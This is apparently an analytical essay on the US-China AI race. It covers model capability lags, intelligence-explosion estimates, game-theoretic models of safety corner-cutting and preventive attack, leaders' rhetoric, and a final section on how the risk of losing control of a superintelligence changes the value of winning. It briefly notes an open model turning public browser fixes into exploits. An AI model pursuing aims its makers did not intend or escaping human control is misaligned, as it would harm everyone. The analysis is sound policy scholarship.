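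A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. Lambert (2026) adds, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, that a single number doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched.

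Even a model that is months behind can be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Building an attack from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix points to the flaw it repairs.

The evidence so far suggests that a lead in AI models lasts months rather than years. According to the German broadcaster DW, China's lag has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months, despite American restrictions on advanced chips. But these measurements come from a period when companies still relied heavily on human researchers, so we cannot infer from them what would happen to the gap if AI did most of the research.

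### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Better AI can speed up research, but each further improvement may be harder to find. Economists who study this compare the two effects using a number usually written r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research done on it doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. When the software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

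| r | Time needed for each doubling, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 2 | 29% shorter |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes one month, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a little over nine months. In reality, progress would slow or stop as the software approached the best that the chips allowed.

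Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both runaway growth and a rapid slowdown. They give about a 60 percent chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. They describe their results as speculative and strongly affected by guesswork.

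The calculation assumes that AI researchers can make progress without extra chips for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) examined this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, research labor could replace computing power, which would allow an intelligence explosion. In another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the best models, research required both, so a shortage of chips would hold back even a huge number of AI researchers. With only four companies in the data, they could not tell which version was right.

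### How size and duration differ

These estimates can be combined with Aschenbrenner's comparison to the Gulf War. If the leader's research speeds up and its rival follows the same path later, the widest gap is the lag multiplied by the speedup. The table treats progress in AI and in weapons as equivalent. This assumption favors the leader because weapons take time to build.

| Lag behind the leader | Gap if research runs 10 times faster | Speedup needed for a 20-year gap |
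|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 60 times |
| 8 months | 6.7 years | 30 times |
| 24 months | 20 years | 10 times |

Given the lags measured in 2026, even a tenfold speedup would leave the leader with a much smaller advantage than the coalition had over Iraq. A seven-year lead in military technology would still matter greatly, and a government could fear a 20-year gap without being certain of one.

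A very large lead can also be brief. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, and its research runs ten times faster for six months before returning to the old pace. Its rival has the same burst four months later. The gap grows from 4 months of progress at the old pace to 40, stays there for two months, and is back to 4 by the end of the tenth month. The leader would have less than a year to make its advantage permanent, for example by disarming the rival or cutting off its supply of chips. If it failed, V could be modest despite the size of the gap.

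The gap would last much longer if the rival lacked the chips to follow the same path or could not copy the leader's methods. The findings below would therefore change the estimate of the prize in different ways.

| Finding | Effect on V | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI research keeps accelerating on a fixed number of chips | Raises it | The same lag in months becomes a larger gap |
| AI companies reach the highest level of security | Raises it | Rivals cannot steal their way back, so the lead lasts longer |
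| Followers stay a few months behind even when AI does most of the research | Lowers it | The lead is short unless the leader uses it quickly |
| Navies can track an enemy's submarines continuously | Raises it | A lead of a given size threatens nuclear deterrence |
| Cheap decoys defeat the best AI tracking systems in exercises | Lowers it | Even a large lead leaves the rival able to retaliate |
| Armies take a decade to make good use of new AI | Lowers it | Rivals catch up before the leader can exploit its lead |

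Outsiders can observe some of these things, such as the lag between released models. But a government that learned how to track every enemy submarine would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and the enemy might not know that its submarines could be tracked. Rivals may therefore have to estimate the size of the prize without the most direct evidence.

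## Whether close or one-sided races are more dangerous

Governments can estimate the gap between two AI programs more easily than they can judge what winning would be worth. Whether a close race is safer than a one-sided one depends on which danger they want to avoid. A state trying to win may cut corners on safety and cause a disaster, such as losing control of its AI, while a state that expects to lose may attack its rival's project. A wide gap could reduce corner-cutting by giving the leader time to be careful, but it could also make an attack more likely because the laggard has more to fear.

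### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of corner-cutting. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

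The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore equals the prize, V, which is the difference between winning and losing when the AI works.

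Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the laggard.
2. If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s.
3. Overtaking is better if s − Δ is more than (1 − e) × s, which means that s is more than Δ/e.
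4. The leader would therefore lose the race if it chose a safety level above Δ/e. It chooses exactly Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as e.

| Gap Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

If the leader in the top row chose a safety level of 0.6, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.5. That would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get if the safer leader won. The leader would then have to cut its own safety, and the cuts would continue until the leader's level reached 0.2.

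In this model, when the teams know each other's capabilities, a wider gap between them never makes a disaster more likely. Halving the prize has the same effect as doubling the gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this property to argue that companies would take more care if they all promised to give away part of any enormous winnings.

The gap affects safety only if the teams know about it. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is, and teams that know nothing all choose the same level of risk. The table shows the chance of disaster in each case when e = 1 and μ = 2, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

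| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know each other's progress, adding teams makes a race more dangerous because it narrows the average gap between the best two, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. This knowledge adds danger because teams that learn they are close drop most of their precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore treat knowledge of a rival's progress as a possible hazard, although they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

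### When the laggard might get lucky

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins, so in the two-team example the laggard never builds anything. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome depend partly on luck. It uses the logistic form of the contest success function with decisiveness m, and this function becomes Armstrong's rule as m goes to infinity.

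The following results are for two states with e = 1 and m = 4 that know each other's capability. They assume each state has chosen a safety level such that neither would gain by changing its own.

| Gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 67% | 38% |
| 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 75% | 17% |

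As the laggard falls further behind, it takes fewer precautions, but it also wins less often and the leader becomes much more careful, so the overall danger falls. If m doubled to 8, two evenly matched rivals would cut their safety to 0.25, and the chance of disaster would rise to 75 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, and drastically reduce safety to win when they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, m. Public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does when decisiveness is low or moderate, and more dangerous only when it is high.

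They also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, for example because its own experiments could cause the accident. The race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's effect on safety grows. This weakens the argument for a wide gap, because a laggard that has cut its safety to 0.33 then endangers everyone even when it loses.

A real lead also does little good if the leader is unaware of it. The United States kept working on the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

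### When a wide gap is worse

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a different answer by modelling a race over multiple periods. In each period, two states decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can choose its most powerful version, which is more likely both to win and to cause a shared disaster, or a weaker one that it understands better. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

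They find that a wide gap is safer than a close race if enmity is only moderate, or if the laggard is so far behind that it would probably lose even by cutting corners on safety. In these cases the laggard waits, and the danger increases if it catches up. A wide gap is more dangerous when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance of winning. The laggard then gambles on an unsafe version, and the danger decreases if it catches up.

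Stafford and colleagues compare rival states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck will probably not cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up. A runner slightly too far back to win fairly has the strongest reason to take a shortcut. In their example, Britain is unlikely to trade safety for speed to match an American weapon, but Russia might.

The leader may take risks too, deploying early to stop a reckless rival from deploying first. Safety research can also increase the danger if it makes a powerful version just safe enough for a state to risk using it.

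China and the United States may be close to the dangerous case. They distrust each other, and researchers in 2026 measured lags of months, short enough that the follower could still win. But the model compares the two states' knowledge of a single technology, so a lag of months between chatbots does not show which side of the threshold they are on.

### Firms that can slow down and wait

In all three models, a disaster follows from the decision to build or deploy something. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g. The danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and it stays the same or rises as the gap widens.

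A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If both firms slow from full speed to the safe pace g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. Which outcomes are possible depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster.

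| Danger of racing | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but never a lasting safe pace |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | A safe pace, but not unconditional racing |

If the firms follow the safe arrangement, the leader holds back while the laggard develops at full speed until it catches up. The two then advance together, no faster than safety knowledge. Catching up is harmless here because the leader's restraint keeps the danger down. The leader holds back only if safety knowledge is not too far behind, and otherwise races on to keep its lead.

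Whether the leader holds back also depends on how the laggard responds. In one example, the leader and safety knowledge both start at 0.2, and the laggard starts at 0.1. If the laggard never slows down, the leader gets 0.3396 by keeping to the safe pace until the laggard catches up and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep the leader racing.

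Fudenberg and Koh show why a hidden gap is a problem, though they do not isolate the effect of the gap's size. If outsiders see each advance only after a delay, a firm can race in secret for that long before its rival responds. With a delay of six months and g at 0.5, it would build a lead worth three months of work at full speed. This makes an agreement to go slowly harder to sustain. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

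An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. In its model, the leading firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would. Competition can push the leader further, because the model assumes that a firm gains proportionally at least as much from an advance when its rival is more advanced. A race with only one serious contender can therefore still reach dangerous technology, but it tends to stop sooner.

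### An experiment with paired players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and included 338 in the main analysis. Of these, 44 percent were South African and 11 percent Polish. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

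Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more right away, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 units, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

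The results supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analyses, and it is fragile. In the simplest analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, the reverse of what the title suggests. In the fullest one, each step ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by 26 percent, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe choice, being ahead was estimated to raise those odds.

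A rival's last move was a better predictor. In the simple analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to turn an even chance into about 70 percent. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure falls to 1.3 and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless players being paired with each other.

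Players usually fell behind because their rivals had chosen Unsafe more often, so researchers cannot fully separate fear of losing from imitation in these data. They could do so by assigning the starting gap at random.

The experiment is weak evidence about governments. Participants risked small payments for a few minutes, while a government would decide through advisers and institutions, with far more at stake. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the models above assume a disaster that everyone shares. Participants also could not attack a rival's project. Their tendency to match a rival is more likely to apply to governments, since players in many other repeated games do the same.

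### The case that parity leads to war

Power transition theory holds that war is most likely when two states are close to equal. A. F. K. Organski proposed it in *World Politics* (1958), against the common view that a balance of power keeps the peace. He argued that a dominant state deters challengers while it is far ahead, and that the danger comes when a dissatisfied rival catches up. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980). They found that among the strongest states since the late nineteenth century, major wars broke out only when one state was overtaking another, and in only about half of those cases.

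Under the theory, an overtaking can be peaceful. The United States overtook Britain without a war, which Organski explained by American satisfaction with the existing order. China's economy, adjusted for price differences, also passed that of the United States in the 2010s without a war. Both states had nuclear weapons, which the earlier contenders lacked. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research with a similar finding, that most arms races are linked to conflict but nuclear buildups are not.

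Organski expected the rising challenger to start the war. In Copeland's account of Germany before 1914, the leading state instead has the motive to start it, because it fears being overtaken.

### What the gap does to the motive for attack

Both claims can be tested with the attack rule. An attack is worthwhile if q × r × L is greater than K, where r is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain a decisive lead. A narrowing gap raises the leader's estimate of r, because the laggard is more likely to break away, while a widening gap raises the laggard's estimate. The same rule therefore covers the leader's fear of being overtaken and the laggard's fear of being left behind.

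Suppose one of two rivals is certain to gain a decisive lead. Losing the race would reduce either side's payoff by 80, and attacking would reduce the attacker's by 10. If the rivals are evenly matched, each puts the probability r that the other will win at 0.5. If one is the four-to-one favorite, the laggard puts r at 0.8 and the leader puts it at 0.2.

| Chance an attack works, q | State of the race | Loss the leader would prevent | Loss the laggard would prevent | Who gains by attacking? |
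|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Level | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| 0.2 | One side well ahead | 3.2 | 12.8 | The laggard |
| 0.4 | Level | 16 | 16 | Both |
| 0.4 | One side well ahead | 6.4 | 25.6 | The laggard |

When an attack is only moderately likely to work, neither side has a motive to attack at parity, but a widening gap gives the laggard one. When an attack is more likely to work, parity is worse in one respect, because both sides have a motive to attack and each must also fear the other's. A wide gap then removes the leader's motive but strengthens the laggard's. A larger prize can also give both sides a motive to attack at parity, as happens when the loss, L, doubles and the chance of success, q, stays the same.

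The gap may also change L. A state has more to lose to a rival 20 years ahead than to one two years ahead, which adds to the laggard's motive. But L stops growing once the rival can impose its will.

The laggard's motive may not last, because the leader's AI could also improve its defenses and lower q. Suppose L stays at 80 and K at 10 as the gap widens.

| Stage | q | r | Expected loss prevented | Does attack pay for the laggard? |
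|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader begins to pull away | 0.4 | 0.6 | 19.2 | Yes |
| The leader is clearly ahead | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12.8 | Yes |
| The leader's AI protects its data centers | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.5 | No |

The laggard is then most dangerous while the gap is growing, and the speed of that growth matters as well as its size. A leader that pulled away within weeks might pass through the dangerous stage before its rival could decide to attack, while a slower one would give the rival time to prepare. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016) in which a rival's estimated time to finish a weapon predicts preventive war better than the fact that it is building one.

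The risk of corner-cutting and the risk of attack differ most clearly when one side is far ahead. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that is hopelessly behind stops taking risks with the technology. It may still have a strong reason to stop the leader, as well as missiles and hackers that it can use without being good at AI. A nuclear-armed state with a weak AI industry could therefore be dangerous as an attacker even if it poses no danger as a competitor in the race.

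The figures for parity also assume that one side will break away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggested that dominance might need a much wider gap than the next level of capability. If so, two sides that expected to stay within a few months of each other would both put r close to zero, and even a very large L would give neither a reason to attack. A gap of a few months is therefore reassuring only to governments that expect it to stay that small once AI does most of the research.

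## What leaders say the AI race is worth

Researchers can measure the gap between two countries' AI models in months, but nobody can measure what winning would be worth, so governments act on guesses. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whatever it can actually do. A government that thinks its rival could soon disarm a nuclear power with an AI-assisted strike might attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is impossible. Burdette and Demelash likewise found the danger of preventive attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring decisive and lasting advantages.

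Talk of total victory can therefore be dangerous even if no such victory is possible, because it gives foreign governments reason to think that losing would harm them badly and that the speaker is determined to win. Suppose a rival thinks an attack has a 40 percent chance of working and would bring it losses of 10. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the other side will pull decisively ahead, and expects to lose 30 if that happens, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 6 and is not worthwhile. If speeches persuade it that the chance is 60 percent and the loss would be 60, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 14.4 and looks worthwhile, although the technology has not changed.

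### American statements since 2017

In 2017 Russian President Vladimir Putin said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *From Technical Goal to Geopolitical Weapon*, a blog essay, treats the remark as the official start of the race. But Russia is not at the forefront of AI, and American leaders have worried mainly about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, traces that worry to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

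In 2021 a US commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, warned that China's progress in AI "should concern all Americans". The concern then narrowed to AGI. According to Transformer, influential people in Washington came to think that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

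The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". *Against racing to AGI* notes that the plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". An executive order that November compared the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Common Dreams (2026). When a reporter asked Trump on September 13, 2026, whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he said the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (AP, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

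American officials disagree about what winning the AI race means. The Biden administration feared that China could gain an irreversible advantage from AGI. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI would arrive soon a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. Sacks mostly describes a contest for market share, which a rival could survive losing. But the Action Plan's first line says the United States is in a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese official reading it cannot easily tell whether that means software exports or subjugation.

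### What Chinese officials say

Chinese leaders also talk about leading in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Xi Jinping telling a study session in October 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". The title of an April 2025 study session on AI emphasized self-reliance, practical applications and orderly development.

Chinese planning documents say much less about AGI than American ones. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine,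 electricity and the internet. Countries can adopt technologies like these at different times without the first country to do so gaining lasting control over the rest.

Modest documents do not rule out a secret program, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported in The Wire China in 2025 that they had found no sign of a large investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They also wrote that most influential policy advisers in China think today's methods are promising but probably not enough to reach AGI. The publication Transformer notes that Beijing has not centralized the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would require. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

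Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about it.

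It is also unclear why China is holding back. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If this is the main reason, China might start to race once it had enough chips. If the main reason is doubt about current methods, a convincing American breakthrough could suddenly remove that doubt.

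### The companies and the race

American technology companies have warned about Chinese competition for nearly a decade, often while asking the government for something. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for faster data center construction and looser copyright rules.

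In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War." Two months later he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage. Some leaders also describe what losing would mean for their rivals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a group of allied countries build AI quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips. Authoritarian states could then become liberal democracies in return for a share of the benefits, or face a superior military. The Chinese Communist Party would probably regard either outcome as defeat.

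On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. According to Common Dreams, one of Amodei's reasons was that AI at his company had been helping more and more to build its successors since about the summer of 2026. This trend could also be a reason to think the prize is larger, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a large one.

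A company head's statement that America must win is weak evidence of what he believes, because he may profit from saying it. A call to slow down seems to go against his interests, so it is better evidence, particularly when he also promises outside auditors permanent access to his company, as Amodei did. But a leading company might also gain from rules that hold back its competitors. Vice President JD Vance suspected something similar and called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. Trump said that only China was celebrating the "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

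### How a false belief could become true

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that the story of a race could be a risk even without a real race, because it could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. In a later chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the American story of a race with China a "fiction". He points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, while strong versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He says the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

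He accepts that some people who tell the story believe it, but notes that many benefit from it through investment or weaker regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare them to past groups that exaggerated foreign threats and had both privileged information and a stake in confrontation. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, also cites critics who think the story exaggerates China's capabilities and promotes commercial interests.

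By falsely claiming that China is racing, American leaders could lead it to race, even if neither country's goals change. Under the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If China sees a 20 percent chance that the United States will hold back, its expected payoff is 2 from holding back and 1.2 from racing. If American speeches persuade China that the chance is only 5 percent, the payoffs fall to 0.5 and 1.05, so China races.

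Some evidence supports parts of this process. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the fear that China might reach AGI first helped shape the October 2022 export controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* says that harsher American controls push China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at one meeting told her that the plan's opening line made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. But her account is a single anecdote, and none of the evidence shows that Beijing has decided to race in response.

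Several of these accounts of China also depend on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the chapter and co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the paper behind much of the Transformer article. They should therefore count as one informed judgment, although other China specialists agree with much of it. His argument is mostly about whether China is competing, so the prize could be large even if he is right.

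### Whether leaders understate the stakes

Some analysts think officials take AI too lightly. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, a government that dismissed AGI as a distraction would be badly unprepared.

Disbelief in superintelligence may make preventive war less likely, but Rendall and colleagues think it could also lead governments to underestimate the danger of rogue AI. How quickly the disbelief fades also matters. A government that gradually came to see a rival's AI as a threat would have years to negotiate, but one that changed its mind within a month would have to decide quickly whether to attack or wait.

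AI could transform every country while giving the first one to build it little lasting advantage, so leaders may be overstating the prize and understating the stakes at the same time. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly takes AI seriously but doubts that there is a decisive advantage to win, because Chinese companies would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence. He would rather talk about winning "the AI future" than a race with a clear end.

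### Kreps on the danger of not knowing

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, and she expects less capable systems that could unsettle governments to arrive sooner. Until AGI arrives, states will find it hard to know what their rivals have, because progress is in data, private code and computing clusters and cannot be counted like missiles. She compares this to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

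Kreps thinks that a faster race could be safer if governments could follow its progress. They would need indicators such as published test results and the amount of computing power used, but not access to a rival's code. Once AGI existed, it might also help leaders in a crisis by simulating how a rival would interpret a move.

Uncertainty can give a government a reason to attack that better information would usually remove. Suppose a government sees a 90 percent chance that a rival's decisive lead would do it 8 units of harm, and a 10 percent chance that it would do 1,000. It thinks the rival has an even chance of gaining that lead, an attack has a 40 percent chance of working, and attacking would itself do the government 10 units of harm. An attack would prevent an expected 21.4 units of harm, more than the 10 it would cause, so it looks worthwhile. If the government learned that the lead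 would do only 8 units of harm, an attack would prevent just 1.6, and it would have no reason to attack. If it learned that the lead would do 1,000, an attack would prevent 200, and it would be more determined to attack.

Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could fall behind, and that shared AI systems might repeat the same mistakes. Brundage thinks speed makes matters worse because it leads developers to neglect safety. The collection's editors also ask whether competition would make transparency less likely. Kreps's case depends more on openness than on speed. A fast race in secret would shorten the uncertain period, but rivals would know just as little during it and have less time to learn more.

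### What speeches and costly acts reveal

Leaders can say almost anything about AI with few consequences, so a foreign government should learn more from their actions than from their statements. Suppose the government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a leader believes the race is winner-take-all. A leader who believed this might say "whoever wins AI wins" 90 percent of the time, while one who only wanted votes or investment might say it 70 percent of the time. Hearing the sentence should then raise the government's estimate to only about 36 percent.

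Putting the country's AI companies under military control would be much stronger evidence. If half of true believers would do this and only 5 percent of others would, seeing it happen should raise the estimate to 81 percent, and not seeing it should lower it to 18 percent.

Both governments' actions have been mixed. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out that the administration behind "Winning the Race" also resumed sales of some Nvidia chips to China. The administration later allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's more capable H200 chips. On April 30, 2026, it tightened compliance rules for electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong (Zhang, 2026).

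| Act | Evidence of a race for a decisive prize | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The United States has restricted advanced chips since 2022 | It has since allowed sales of some of them |
| Spending | American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers | Much of this could be for profit, and the Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 was $1.8 billion |
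| Secrecy | China told its AI leaders to avoid the United States | Chinese companies publish leading models, and the American Action Plan endorses open models |

Selling chips to a rival makes little sense for a government that thinks its survival depends on reaching AGI first, but more sense for one that wants the world to use American technology. Sacks has argued that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than China building its own. Rendall and colleagues see the looser controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. They also find less secrecy and looser control of technology than in the nuclear arms race.

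Interviews and exercises can come closer to what officials think in private. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders and considers how AI could affect deterrence, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its situation. In the exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, belief in a first-mover advantage was linked to more aggressive recommendations, but the exercise does not show whether speeches create that belief. Researchers could test that by giving officials two versions of the same briefing, only one of which calls the rivalry a race, and asking how much risk they would accept.

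Less than two weeks after Trump's remark in Ireland, the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The United States said both sides had accepted this name, but the Chinese statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026). The Chinese name fits the country's planning documents, which treat AI as a general technology, though a name, like a speech, commits a government to little.

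Agreeing to talk requires little of either government, and a government racing in secret could also agree to it. The dialogue would reveal more if either side let the other inspect its data centers or gave up something useful, such as a planned training run. The incident channel could help even if neither side trusted the other. If an AI program broke into a power company's network, for example, the victim's government could ask whether the other had ordered the attack before deciding how to respond.

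## How the risk of losing control changes the value of winning

A state that builds superintelligence first may be unable to control it. If the AI pursued aims its makers did not intend, the winner of the race would suffer the same disaster as the loser. Rendall and colleagues think the real question is whether humans would remain in control, and they compare people who speculate about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

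This danger makes winning less attractive, but it can also make a rival's victory more frightening. Both effects appear in a small model with four quantities:

- G is what the winner gains if it keeps control of its AI.
- L is what the loser loses in that case.
- d is the chance that the winner loses control.
- D is what a loss of control costs each state.

The winner's expected payoff is (1 − d)G − dD, and the loser's expected loss is (1 − d)L + dD. The table uses G = L = 80 and D = 100.

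| Chance of losing control, d | What winning is worth | What a rival's victory costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 84 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 90 |

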